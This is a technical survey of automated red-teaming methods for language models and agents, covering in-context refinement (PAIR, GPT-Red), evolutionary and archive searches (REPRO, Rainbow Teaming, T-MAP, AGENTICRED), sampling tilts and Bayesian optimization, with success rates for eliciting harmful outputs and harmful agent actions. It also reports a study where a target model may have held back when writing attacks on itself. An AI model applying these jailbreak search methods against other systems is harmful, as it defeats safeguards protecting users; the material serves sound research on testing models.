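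Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the reference answers to be correct. The other 6.4% matter because a wrong reference answer can cause a correct response to be counted as a failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% of the questions that started from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. If 6.4% of those questions had wrong reference answers, up to 6.4 of the 36 percentage points could be false alarms.

Huang and colleagues also compared *PROBELLM* with PAIR and with AutoDetect, an earlier system for finding weaknesses, using Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The target failed 71% to 90% of *PROBELLM*'s questions, 38% to 67% of AutoDetect's and 35% to 46% of PAIR's. This is weak evidence against PAIR, which wasn't designed to write exam questions. Huang and colleagues allowed it at most three revisions and call it a reference point, not a strict competitor. The three systems also differ in more than their search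 rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much of *PROBELLM*'s advantage comes from the tree and how much from tools such as web search.

### Why these searches start fast and then stall

A language model's training text contains many examples of leading questions, persuasion and common misconceptions, so the model can guess before its first attempt that naming a false winner will work better than expressing vague doubt. A program that changes words at random would have to discover this by trial and error.

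PAIR's results show how much this head start matters. When Chao and colleagues removed the example inputs from the proposer's instructions, success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. Removing the request for a note on each improvement lowered it only to 87%. They also separately tested three versions of the instructions, each suggesting a different style of persuasion, and one version alone found 82 of the 88 successes. But knowledge isn't enough if the proposer refuses to use it. GPT-3.5 was a worse proposer than the much smaller Vicuna-13B, with 69% success against 78%, which Chao and colleagues attribute partly to GPT-3.5's safety training.

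One of several causes of the stall is the limited length of the history. If each attempt adds 1,000 tokens and the proposer rereads everything each time, it rereads 45,000 tokens over ten rounds and almost five million over a hundred. Eventually the history no longer fits in the context, and the tester has to shorten it. The proposer then has less to reread, but it may lose the detail that explained why an early attempt nearly worked.

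Language models also repeat themselves. In Chao and colleagues' tests, performance dropped in chains longer than 50 rounds because the proposer got stuck in a loop. Running several chains helps, but separate chains don't share results and may all begin with the same idea.

The proposer has no reliable measure of its own uncertainty, which is the hardest of its problems to fix with better instructions. The history contains a score for every input already tried but no estimate of the chance that an untried one will work. A proposer may therefore keep refining an idea that has failed twenty times instead of returning to one it has tried only once. *PROBELLM* addresses this with an uncertainty bonus based on test counts, and Bayesian optimization uses its surrogate, but neither helps with failures that none of the proposer's ideas cover.

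### Refinement and fresh attempts at equal cost

Skapars and Manino compared refinement with fresh attempts using BLOOM, an *automated auditor*, which is a complete system that plans tests, runs them and reports failures. BLOOM needs only a short description of a behavior and works in four stages:

1. *Understanding:* a language model works out what the behavior involves.
2. *Ideation:* it invents varied scenarios in which the behavior might appear.
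3. *Rollout:* it plays the user in a conversation with the target for each scenario.
4. *Judgment:* it scores each conversation for how strongly the target showed the behavior.

Skapars and Manino changed only the rollout stage. Their version of PAIR runs several conversations per scenario and revises its strategy between them. To keep the history short, the proposer receives only the last three conversations in full, plus the score and strategy from every earlier round. Its instructions are to build on the best round, return to that round if the latest one did worse, and make small changes after high scores and large ones after low scores.

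The main comparison used 100 scenarios of three turns each to test whether Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, would encourage self-harm. BLOOM's own judge was the open model Gemma 4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 later rescored the same conversations.

| Method | Average score, Gemma 4 | Average score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 23.5% | not reported |
| Best of 8 conversations | 51.0% | 44.3% |
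| Token-level input search (BEAST) | 31.7% | 33.4% |
| Token-level input search (FLRT) | 33.5% | 33.4% |
| Refinement by the auditor | 66.2% | 55.4% |

These are average scores for how strongly the behavior appeared, so 66.2% doesn't mean that the target failed in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Every method except the single conversation ran for about the same time. In that time, refinement completed seven conversations and best-of-N completed eight, because refinement's proposer had more to read and write. Refinement scored higher than best-of-N with fewer target queries, 21 per scenario against 24.

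The token-level methods, which edit the user's message piece by piece using the target's token probabilities, beat only the single conversation.

Refinement's lead over best-of-8 shrinks from 15 points to 11 with the second judge. Some shrinkage is expected, because the proposer was revising its strategy to score better with the first judge. The remaining lead is well outside the margin of error, but it may not be typical. Skapars and Manino tested six combinations of model and behavior, and methods that don't change the target's sampling mostly did no better than best-of-N.

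Their highest scores came from a different kind of method, called LogitTilt, which changes how the target chooses its words. At each step it calculates the target's next-token probabilities twice, once normally and once with an added instruction to show the behavior. It then samples from a combination of the two:

log-score of a token = log *p*(normal) + β log *p*(with the instruction)

LogitTilt scored 99.5% in the same setting, and 100% when combined with refinement. This kind of test shows whether the target has such responses within its normal range, and what they look like. It doesn't show that a user could get them by writing a better message, because the added instruction affects the responses directly. For single replies, ordinary sampling needed between 11 and 898 attempts to match the score of one LogitTilt sample. The method requires the target's token probabilities, so a tester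 who sees only text can't use it.

One of the other behaviors, mentioning goblins in an unrelated conversation, was a harmless quirk OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. On this test, Best-of-8 scored between 11% and 13% on all four models, barely above the judge's lowest mark of about 10%. Adding refinement to LogitTilt raised the score in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and behavior, but lowered it on the goblin test for three of the four models. The user isn't allowed to bring up goblins first, so persuasion is little help, and a proposer's general knowledge of how models fail offers few clues.

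### Longer searches with a stronger proposer

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested the value of feedback over longer searches. GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, but the proposer in this experiment was an ordinary internal language model that had fixed weights and didn't refuse harmful requests. The target was a GPT-5-series model. Each task gave it a high-priority instruction and left an empty slot in a lower-priority message. The proposer had to fill the slot with text that made the target break the instruction.

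The proposer either made independent attempts or made the same number of queries in sequence and saw the result of each. Success rose with more queries in both conditions, but it was higher with sequential queries, and the gap widened as queries increased. Wallace and colleagues show this in a graph without giving numbers, so the exact size of the advantage is unclear.

This widening gap contrasts with PAIR, where Chao and colleagues found that long chains soon stopped helping. The difference is most likely due to better proposers. PAIR's proposer, Mixtral 8x7B, dates from 2023 and had to keep everything in one conversation. The newer proposer can save drafts as files, edit them and write code that generates variants, so it relies less on a growing history. It may also have had richer feedback, because the query tool can return token probabilities and judges' comments as well as the target's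 response. The advantage will probably be smaller for a tester who sees only text.

Wallace and colleagues found a similar benefit with GPT-5.5, again without special training. They used scenarios from a 2025 contest in which participants hid malicious instructions in content that AI agents read. GPT-5.5 roughly matched human testers when it wrote a single attack, and it did better when it could query the target and revise.

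### Diagnosing a failed test and writing the next one

In all these methods, the proposer has to work out why an attempt didn't succeed and then write a new one. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) separated these two jobs in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. They tested AI agents in simulated telecom, customer-management, workflow and coding systems, where the judge checked whether the agent had actually carried out the harmful action. In each comparison the same model did every job, and only the session it worked in changed.

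When separate sessions did both the diagnosis and the proposal, 57.3% of the attacks succeeded. Success rose to 63.2% when the target itself diagnosed why the attack had failed, in the session where it had resisted it. Success fell to 46.2% when the target also had to write the next attempt.

The target is good at diagnosis because its session contains the instructions, tool results and reasoning behind its response, much of which an outside critic never sees. When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from that session, the success rate of later attempts fell by 6 to 17 points. They measured only whether a diagnosis led to better attempts, so a useful diagnosis may not accurately explain why the target had resisted.

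Refusals explain much of why the target is weak at proposing attacks. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8% when the target had to write the next attack against itself. But GPT-5.1 in one agent framework refused on only 3.6% of tasks, and its success on direct requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%, so its proposals were apparently weaker even when it cooperated. Kang and colleagues suggest it may have been holding back, but they don't claim to know its motive.

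The same division of labor is easy to apply to the tennis question. After the target sticks with Djokovic as its answer, the tester asks it, in the same conversation, why it gave that answer. If it replies that the user gave no score or source, the tester passes that explanation to a separate proposer, which writes the next message. Refusals should be less of a problem with harmless tests like this one, although Kang and colleagues tested only harmful goals.

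Asking for a diagnosis uses a query to the target. In a single-turn search, this roughly doubles the number of queries for each unsuccessful attempt, so a tester with a fixed number of queries can make only about half as many attempts, though they are better informed. In agent tests, where one attempt can involve dozens of steps, an extra question adds proportionally far less.

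## Evolutionary search and archives of varied failures

Evolutionary search uses a population of inputs instead of a chain of revisions. Its standard form is the genetic algorithm, which chemists use on molecules much as testers use it on text.

### A genetic algorithm on text

In the tennis example, a genetic algorithm might work like this:

1. *Population:* The tester writes 24 messages that press the target to change its answer. The target responds to all of them, and the judge scores the responses.
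2. *Selection:* The program picks parents from the population, favoring messages with high scores.
3. *Mutation:* It changes something in a parent. A message that cites a newspaper might now cite the tournament's website.
4. *Crossover:* It combines two parents. If one names Zverev and the other claims the user was in the stadium, their offspring can do both.
5. *Replacement:* The offspring go to the target and the judge, and the better ones take the places of weaker messages. The next generation starts again at step 2.

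Most versions also carry a few of the best inputs, called elites, into the next generation unchanged. Elites keep their old scores, so they need no new queries. With a population of *N* and *E* elites, the first population and *g* further generations cost

*Q* = *N* + *g*(*N* − *E*)

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses a population of 24 with three elites, so the first generation takes 24 queries and each later one takes 21. A budget of 1,000 queries allows the first generation and 46 more. Inputs within a generation are independent, so the tester can send them all at once. At 40 seconds a round, the 47 generations take about half an hour, while 1,000 queries sent one after another would take 11 hours.

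Keeping old scores saves queries, but it can let a weak input survive for many generations because of one lucky result, since the target's responses are partly random. Retesting the elites would fix this but require *E* extra queries per generation.

A simple program can mutate a message by swapping words, or cross two messages by joining the first half of one to the second half of the other. Much of the output is nonsense, and testing it uses up queries. Many recent systems therefore use a language model instead. In REPRO, the model reads two or three successful parents, identifies what each does well and writes a message that combines their techniques.

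This makes evolution harder to distinguish from in-context search. TAP is already close to a genetic algorithm without crossover, since a language model writes variations and the ten best survive. The main remaining difference is the model's input. An in-context proposer receives the search history, which grows with every attempt, while a mutator receives only a few parents. The mutator's thousandth proposal therefore takes no more compute than its first, but its input may never include an idea that failed hundreds of queries ago.

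### How much of the success comes from evolution

REPRO succeeded on every harmful request against all 36 models in its main tests. For the 211 requests with surviving query logs, the median was 24 target queries, the size of the first population, so REPRO solved more than half of these requests before any evolution. For those requests, it amounted to best-of-24 sampling with well-chosen starting messages. REPRO scored the whole first population before stopping, so a request that succeeded on the first message still counted as 24 queries.

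Evolution matters for the remaining requests, which were much more expensive. The mean cost was 161 queries, and the longest search took 5,589.

In most runs, up to eight of REPRO's first 24 messages came from attacks that had worked on earlier requests, and its library of strategies carried over from one target model to the next. The later requests' counts leave out the queries that produced this material, so even the figure of 24 queries is incomplete. Alotaibi and Ahmed point this out and say they have not yet separated the value of the stored material from the value of the search.

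Their best evidence for evolution comes from a smaller test with 50 requests and two targets. They cleared the stored material, limited each search to 100 iterations and removed one component at a time. The full system succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-4o-mini and 98% of those to Llama-3.3-70B. Without crossover, success fell to 90% on both. Without elites, it fell to 90% on GPT-4o-mini and 94% on Llama-3.3-70B. Each difference comes from two to five requests in a single run, and no pairwise comparison was statistically significant after correction, so the results suggest that crossover helps but don't establish it.

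Alotaibi and Ahmed also give two warnings about the headline result. First, they copied all the figures for rival methods from other papers, which used different judges, query budgets and model versions, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. Second, the same judge, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, scored candidates during the search and determined the reported success rate. The search stopped as soon as Qwen3-8B accepted a response, so every false positive counted as a solved request.

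To check their judge, Qwen3-8B, Alotaibi and Ahmed had Mistral-Small and GPT-4 rescore 365 responses. They conclude that Qwen3-8B was the strictest of the three, but their table of counts shows that it was the most lenient. The totals are consistent only if Qwen3-8B accepted 237 responses, Mistral-Small 223 and GPT-4 189. On that reading, GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 responses that Qwen3-8B accepted, or 23%. The 100% success rate may therefore include many false positives.

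### An archive with one place for each kind of input

A genetic algorithm that rewards only high scores tends to fill its population with variants of one good input, which makes it poorly suited to finding many kinds of failure. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, avoids this by keeping an *archive* of the best input found so far in each of many categories, so inputs compete only within their own category.

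Suppose a tester wants to know when a model gives up correct answers. The archive could be a grid with ten subjects as rows, such as tennis and chemistry, and ten kinds of pressure as columns, such as anger and claims of first-hand experience. The search then goes as follows:

1. Write one input for each cell of the grid, query the target and store the input with its response and score.
2. Pick a parent at random from the archive, such as a tennis message in which the user claims to have been in the stadium.
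3. Pick a cell to aim for, such as chemistry and first-hand experience.
4. Have the mutator rewrite the parent to fit that cell. The new message might dispute a boiling point and claim that the user measured it.
5. Send the new message to the target and score the response.
6. If the cell is empty or the new score is higher than the stored one, put the new message in the cell. Otherwise discard it, and return to step 2.

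The original algorithm, as *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes it, mutates the parent at random and then works out which cell the result belongs to. A language model can follow instructions about subject and style, so the tester can choose the cell before the mutation.

The weakness of a large grid is that each cell receives few attempts. A ten-by-ten archive has 100 cells. With a budget of 1,000 queries, trying each cell once leaves 900 queries, an average of nine more per cell. If the program picks cells at random for these, about five cells will receive four or fewer, and about seven will receive 14 or more.

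Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a failure, regardless of cell. Ten attempts then find a failure with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, so about 40 of the 100 cells hold one. The other 60 look safe, but the model is just as likely to fail there. If the attempts were independent, ten in a row without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. A five-by-five grid gives each cell 40 attempts and finds a failure in about 22 of its 25 cells. The coarser grid holds fewer failures, but its empty cells are better evidence of safety.

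These figures assume that the search doesn't use earlier results to guide later attempts. MAP-Elites is worth using on a small budget only if an input that works in one cell helps the search find one that works in another.

### Whether one cell's success helps another

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to use this kind of archive to find inputs that make language models fail. In one harmless test, they searched for trivia questions that Llama 2 7B answered wrongly, using a larger Llama model to supply the reference answers. The archive had a cell for each combination of topic, question word and length. They compared adapting questions from the archive with writing each one from scratch. Writing from scratch already filled 90% of the cells, and the stored questions had an average score of 0.79. Adapting questions from the archive raised these figures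 to 97% and 0.91.

Their main experiments used harmful requests and a ten-by-ten grid of risk categories and attack styles. One language model rewrote each parent input for a new cell, and another judged whether the target's response was more harmful than the stored one. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored inputs succeeded against two small Llama models. Two simpler versions, one that wrote every input from scratch and one that adapted inputs only within their own cell, did worse against Llama 2 7B, so transfer between cells seems to help.

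The efficiency of this search depends on what counts as an iteration. The search can process candidates in batches of 16 to 64, and a similarity filter discards about 24% of them before they reach the target. If an iteration is one candidate, 2,000 iterations take about 1,500 queries, or 15 per cell. If an iteration is a batch, they take between 24,000 and 97,000 queries, or up to 970 per cell. Samvelyan and colleagues list heavy computation as a limitation.

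A full grid doesn't guarantee varied failures. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the stored inputs became much more alike, with a score for shared wording rising from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was filling many cells with lightly edited versions of a few strong inputs, so a tester who counted full cells would have thought it had improved.

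Another experiment compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on 100 specified harmful requests, using the same language model to write the inputs for both. Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 inputs and PAIR produced 2,000. One safety classifier counted successes on 41 requests for Rainbow Teaming and 11 for PAIR. The benchmark's own classifier counted 7 and 1. Rainbow Teaming did better on both counts, but the counts differ so much that the size of its lead is unclear.

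A further experiment shows why testers should run a new search after a model has been repaired. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse the inputs in 12 archives. The success rate of inputs from three held-out archives then fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they reran the whole search on the repaired model, it still filled an archive in which 39% of the inputs succeeded.

### Mutations that use the transcript

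Rainbow Teaming gives its mutator the parent message and a description of the new cell, but not the target's response, so the mutator can't determine why the parent worked or why earlier attempts in the new cell failed. The missing response matters more when the target is an AI agent, because an agent can fail at any of several steps. For example, it may accept a harmful request but then call a tool incorrectly, so that nothing happens.

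*T-MAP* (2026) adds this information. Its archive is an eight-by-eight grid of risk types and attack styles. In each round, the program picks a parent from a cell that has had some success and chooses a second cell at random to improve. One language model reads both transcripts and notes what helped the parent and what went wrong in the second cell. The program also records which steps from one tool to another have succeeded, such as going from listing a workspace's channels to searching its messages. The mutator uses all of this to write the next input. The judge grades each run as refused, failed with an error, partly completed or completed, so the search can build on near misses.

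The main experiments tested an agent based on GPT-5-mini in five environments, which gave it tools for running code, using Slack and Gmail, browsing the web and working with files. T-MAP filled the 64 cells once and then made 300 more attempts, or about 5.7 attempts per cell in total. The table gives averages across the five environments. The success rate is the share of cells whose best input led the agent to complete a harmful action. The three-run figures average the separate results for each environment.

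| Method | Success, main run | Success, average of three runs | Different successful tool sequences, main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per cell | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.2 |
| Repeated independent attempts | 10.0% | 10.5% | 6.0 |
| Refinement within each cell | 15.6% | 14.6% | 9.2 |
| Standard evolution | 32.5% | 22.4% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 54.8% | 21.8 |

All the methods except the first had 300 attempts in each environment. "Standard evolution" follows Rainbow Teaming, and the repeated independent attempts are a form of best-of-N with the same language model as proposer, so this is close to the comparison a tester needs. Standard evolution beat independent attempts by about 12 percentage points over three runs, but by 22 points in the main run, so a single run of an evolutionary search can be misleading. T-MAP's results were more stable, and its lead over standard evolution was much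 larger than the variation between runs.

In a separate test of its components, T-MAP's success rate was 58.4%. It fell to 49.8% without the notes on transcripts and to 45.7% without the record of tool steps. Both parts give the mutator information about earlier attempts, so much of T-MAP's advantage probably comes from the same kind of feedback that in-context search uses.

T-MAP's extra language-model calls don't account for its advantage. A full run cost less than $5 in four of the environments and $13.67 in the file environment. At the listed token prices, about a third of the total went to the models that wrote, diagnosed and judged the attempts, and the rest went to the target. Even if a best-of-N search had a free proposer and judge, the same money would buy only about 50% more attempts, or somewhat more because refused attempts end early. Those extra attempts are unlikely to close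 a fivefold gap in success.

The mutator matters at least as much as the search rule. In the code environment, T-MAP succeeded in 56.2% of cells with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacking model but only 18.8% with Gemma-4-31B-IT, partly because weaker models wrote worse inputs and diagnoses. Models with stronger safety training also refused more often to write attacks.

### Evolving the whole testing system

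Evolution can also work on the search method itself. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolves complete testing programs. GPT-5 reads an archive of earlier programs and their success rates and writes three new ones. The pipeline tries each on 16 harmful requests, runs the best on 50 and adds it to the archive. The cycle repeats for ten generations.

The evolved programs beat the hand-designed ones. On Llama-2-7B, the best evolved program succeeded on 96% of requests, compared with 60% for the strongest earlier method in the comparison. That program itself contained a small genetic algorithm, with elites, crossover and mutation. It also worked on models that were not used during evolution, succeeding on 100% of requests to GPT-5.1 and 48% of those to Claude Haiku 4.5.

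Yuan and colleagues report target queries per success only for the finished programs. The best program needed 94 on GPT-5.1 and 736 on Claude Haiku 4.5. For evolving the programs, they instead report five days on three graphics processors, which they value at roughly $500 to $1,000 at cloud prices. The queries used in evolution can be roughly estimated from the number of program runs. Each generation tries three programs on 16 requests each and one on 50, which makes 98 runs, or 980 over ten generations. If each run made 100 target queries (an invented figure), evolution would use 98,000. That adds about ten queries per request if the programs are later used on 10,000 requests, but 1,960 if they are used on only 50, far more than the 94 reported for GPT-5.1.

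Leaving these queries out is easier to justify here than for a search run directly on an expensive model, because the programs evolved against small open models on computers that a research institute provided. A tester with a limited budget for GPT-5.1 would spend none of it on evolution. But a comparison with a method that needs no preparation should still include these queries.

The pipeline also depends heavily on the programs it starts with. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two programs in the initial archive, the results stopped improving after the second generation. GPT-5 also kept reusing familiar ideas, and in one series all ten generations used attack templates and genetic operators. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the research papers in the model's training data. Adding a reward for unusual attacks made the successful inputs more varied, but the programs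 remained alike.

### Where evolutionary search fits

Evolutionary search is easy to set up and runs well in parallel, so it suits a target that is cheap to query but slow to respond. The tester also has a usable result at any point, because the archive holds one example for each category. Evolutionary search is a poor choice when each query is expensive and the mutator has little information to guide its changes.

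The categories are harder to improve, because the tester has to choose them before knowing how the model fails. In the grid of subjects and kinds of pressure, a wrong answer caused by a confusing date would go into whichever cell the search was targeting. It would compete there with unrelated failures, and the archive would keep only one of them. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest storing several inputs per cell and having the program discover categories automatically. An easier precaution is to log every failure, including those the archive discards, and to run a short open-ended search first so that the categories reflect the model's actual failures.

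An archive also gives little guidance on which cell to query next. Rainbow Teaming favors cells with low scores, reasoning that they have the most room for improvement. But a score can be low because the search has hardly tried the cell or because the target model is robust there. If the model never fails on basic arithmetic, this rule will keep sending queries to the arithmetic cells. Choosing cells by failure rate plus an uncertainty bonus, as *PROBELLM* does with questions, would avoid that.

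## Bayesian optimization and bandits over prompts

Bayesian optimization uses a surrogate model to predict the score of every prompt the tester could send next and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Neither an in-context proposer nor an archive does this. The surrogate can score a million prompts without sending any of them to the target.

### Predicting the score of an untested prompt

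The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It takes numbers as input, so a language model first converts each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and the Gaussian process assumes that prompts with similar embeddings tend to get similar scores.

A function called the kernel, *k*, sets how closely the scores of two prompts should vary together, given their embeddings. Suppose the tester has queried a set of prompts *X* and received scores *y*, and the surrogate expected a score of μ for every prompt before testing. For an untested prompt *x*, it predicts a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *s*²:

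*m* = μ + *k*(*x*, *X*) *K*⁻¹ (*y* − μ)

*s*² = *k*(*x*, *x*) − *k*(*x*, *X*) *K*⁻¹ *k*(*X*, *x*)

*K* is the table of kernel values for every pair of tested prompts. With a single tested prompt, the formulas reduce to

*m* = μ + ρ(*y* − μ) and *s* = σ√(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the expected correlation between the two scores and σ is the standard deviation before testing.

In the tennis example, suppose the judge gives 0 for a firm correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a failure. Before testing, the surrogate predicts a score of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The tester sends a message in which the user claims to have been in the stadium, and the target gives a wavering answer that scores 0.4. For a close paraphrase, whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with the first message's, the predicted score rises to 0.37 and the standard deviation falls to 0.17.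 For a message about a boiling point, with a correlation of 0.1, the predicted score rises only to 0.13 and the standard deviation stays at about 0.4, because the tennis query provides little information about chemistry.

The kernel also has settings called length scales, which determine how quickly the correlation falls as embeddings become less alike. The program fits them to the results so far. Lee and colleagues fit a separate length scale for each number in the embedding, so the surrogate can learn to ignore features that don't affect the score. In chemistry, poor settings have made Bayesian optimization look much weaker than it is.

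### Choosing the next query

The search now needs a rule for turning predictions into a choice. The most common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a prompt would beat the best score so far, counting zero if it falls short:

EI = (*m* − *b*)*F*(*z*) + *s* *f*(*z*), with *z* = (*m* − *b*)/*s*

Here *b* is the best score so far, *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and *f* is its density. A prompt can have a high expected improvement because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

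Suppose the best score is 0.4 and the tester is choosing between two prompts:

| | Uncertain prompt | Familiar prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Chance of beating 0.4 | 25% | 16% |
| Average gain if it does | 0.18 | 0.026 |
| Expected improvement | 0.045 | 0.004 |

The search queries the uncertain prompt, even though its predicted score is lower. The familiar prompt is probably another near miss, and even if it beats 0.4, it is very unlikely to do so by enough to matter.

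*Chatter Attack* (2026), which looks for prompt prefixes that make a model use excessive resources, still uses a Gaussian process with expected improvement. But expected improvement is designed to find one highest score. Once a prompt has scored 1, the maximum, no other prompt can improve on it, so expected improvement doesn't direct the search toward a second failure.

Lee and colleagues solve this by capping the score part of *b* at the failure threshold, so every likely failure still counts as an improvement. They also subtract a penalty for wording that a prompt shares with failures already found. The program raises the penalty when the failures become too alike and lowers it when they are varied enough.

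*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. It keeps only the prompts whose predicted score plus a chosen multiple of the standard deviation reaches the failure threshold, then queries the most uncertain of them. With a threshold of 0.5 and a multiple of one, the uncertain prompt in the table just qualifies (0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50) and the familiar one doesn't (0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40).

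### Adapting the method to text

In many engineering problems, the inputs are continuous quantities such as temperature and pressure, which a program can adjust smoothly to maximize expected improvement. This doesn't work for prompts, because most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any text. The simplest solution is to collect a large pool of prompts, calculate expected improvement for each, and choose the one with the highest value, but this search can never find a failure outside the pool.

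Lee and colleagues extend the pool by allowing up to three word replacements in each prompt. The program uses one surrogate to choose a promising prompt from the pool and another to choose the edits. A language model suggests up to 40 replacements for a word, and the program considers at most 20 words at a time. Because this allows up to about 73 million ways to change three words, the program chooses replacements one at a time, each time making the one that the second surrogate rates best. Choosing three replacements this way takes about 2,400 predictions and no queries to the target.

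A small edit to a prompt can change the response a lot. When the chatbot BlenderBot-3B was asked what it would bring to a desert island, its response was food and water. When the search changed "bring" to "grab", its response was that it would grab a gun and go to the nearest town.

Bayesian optimization is sequential, since each result changes the next prediction. At 40 seconds a query, 20,000 queries would take more than nine days. Lee and colleagues send ten at a time, which reduces this to about 22 hours. The ten prompts with the highest expected improvement are often near-copies, so the program considers the top 200 and chooses ten whose predicted scores are not closely correlated.

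The surrogate also slows down as results accumulate. The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, so 20,000 results take 8,000 times as much as 1,000. Lee and colleagues fit the surrogate to a subset of at most 1,000 results, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. Even so, one edit-based search with 20,000 queries took 13 hours on one GPU, or about 2.3 seconds per query.

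### What Bayesian Red Teaming found

Bayesian Red Teaming (Lee et al., 2023) mainly targeted BlenderBot-3B, which is now far out of date. A reply counted as a failure if a classifier labeled it offensive. The search began with 50 random queries. In the pool of machine-written questions, only 0.8% of random queries produced a failure, so the first 50 had a 33% chance of including at least one. The surrogate model could still learn from these queries because the classifier gave graded scores.

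The table shows the share of 20,000 queries that produced failures with three of the pools.

| Method | Machine-written questions | Casual chat | Adversarial chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool size | 1,000,000 | 116,000 | 63,000 |
| Random choice | 0.8% | 1.1% | 25.2% |
| Most offensive inputs first | 7.8% | 4.8% | 57.2% |
| Pool search | 10.3% | 4.3% | 50.2% |
| Supervised generator | 12.0% | 16.4% | 52.6% |
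| Edit-based search | 39.1% | 44.0% | 65.2% |

With the machine-written questions, random choice found about 160 failures, pool search about 2,060 and edit-based search about 7,820. The failures from edit-based search were also less alike in wording than those from random choice, so edit-based search wasn't only producing near-copies.

Pool search looks less impressive beside the second row. That method sorts the pool by how offensive the inputs are and sends the worst 20,000, without using any results from the target. It did better than pool search with two of the three pools. A tester who already has a good guess about which inputs cause failures may therefore gain little from a surrogate. The surrogate was more useful when Lee and colleagues removed the offensive inputs from the machine-written questions. Sorting the remaining inputs then succeeded on 3.1% of queries, pool search on 6.4%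 and edit-based search on 15.6%. (Both searches also used the inputs' offensiveness scores in this test.)

The supervised generator is a language model trained on inputs that had already produced offensive replies. To find those inputs, Lee and colleagues gave it the target's responses to the whole pool, which took a million queries on top of the 20,000 in the table. Those million queries alone would have found about 8,000 failures. When they are included, the generator succeeded on about 1% of its queries, hardly better than random choice. It could be worthwhile, but only if it were reused for many later searches.

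Lee and colleagues did not include an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether a surrogate uses 20,000 queries better than a policy does.

Human raters checked the classifier by judging 500 random test cases from the casual-chat experiment for each of three methods. They found 186 offensive exchanges from edit-based search and 48 from the supervised generator, which confirmed edit-based search's lead. But they agreed with the classifier on only 131 of the 224 cases (58%) it had flagged for edit-based search, and on 28% of those it had flagged for the generator.

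The method also worked on larger models of the time. With 5,000 queries to a friendly chatbot built on GPT-3.5, random choice from the adversarial-chat pool succeeded on 10.7% of queries, pool search on 40.4% and edit-based search on 64.2%.

### Starting with results from other models

Bayesian Red Teaming starts with no information about which prompts are difficult. ProEval assumes that models often fail on the same questions, so it uses results from earlier tests of other models to set the Gaussian process's mean and kernel before it queries the target.

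Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on yes-or-no reasoning questions and grade-school math problems. They repeated each 100-query search ten times. Some methods chose questions from a fixed pool. Others gave Gemini 3 Pro a few existing questions, called anchors, and asked it to write a harder one. All the surrogate-based methods in the table use ordinary text embeddings.

| Method | Failures, reasoning | Failures, math |
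|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Surrogate's choice from the pool | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New questions without anchors | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New questions from random anchors | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| New questions from the surrogate's anchors | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| Surrogate's anchors, with topics chosen by a bandit | 26.0% | 31.3% |

The comparison between random anchors and anchors chosen with the surrogate is the most informative, because both conditions used the same question writer and instructions. Using the surrogate nearly doubled the failure rate on reasoning and more than quadrupled it on math.

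The last method also chooses a topic for each new question, using an upper confidence bound like the one in *PROBELLM*, so that the questions don't all resemble the anchors. On reasoning, it found fewer failures than Gemini 3 Pro did without anchors, but the failures it found were more varied.

The 100 queries don't include the earlier tests of other models. A developer who tests every new model on the same questions already has those results, but an outside tester might have to pay for them. The question writer's errors also affect the results. Huang, Zeng and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% of them correctly. On seven of the other eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash was also wrong, often with the same wrong answer, so wrong reference answers led to more missed failures than false ones in this small sample.

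### Following errors through Wikipedia

A simpler approach skips the Gaussian process and looks for inputs that resemble known failures. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, call their version stochastic error ascent. It searches 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia for facts that a model gets wrong:

1. Pick 40 paragraphs from 13 broad subject categories.
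2. Have GPT-4o write 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, including rephrasings, and put them to the target.
3. Mark the paragraphs on which the target gets more than half the questions wrong.
4. Find the 50 paragraphs most similar to each marked one, and pick 40 at random from all of these for the next round.
5. Drop marked paragraphs that have led mostly to paragraphs the target knows well, and return to step 2.

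Twenty rounds take 20,000 questions. Similarity to past errors was a useful guide for the search. With the full method, the target's overall error rate rose steeply at first and then leveled off, but it hardly rose when Song and colleagues replaced the similarity search with random choice.

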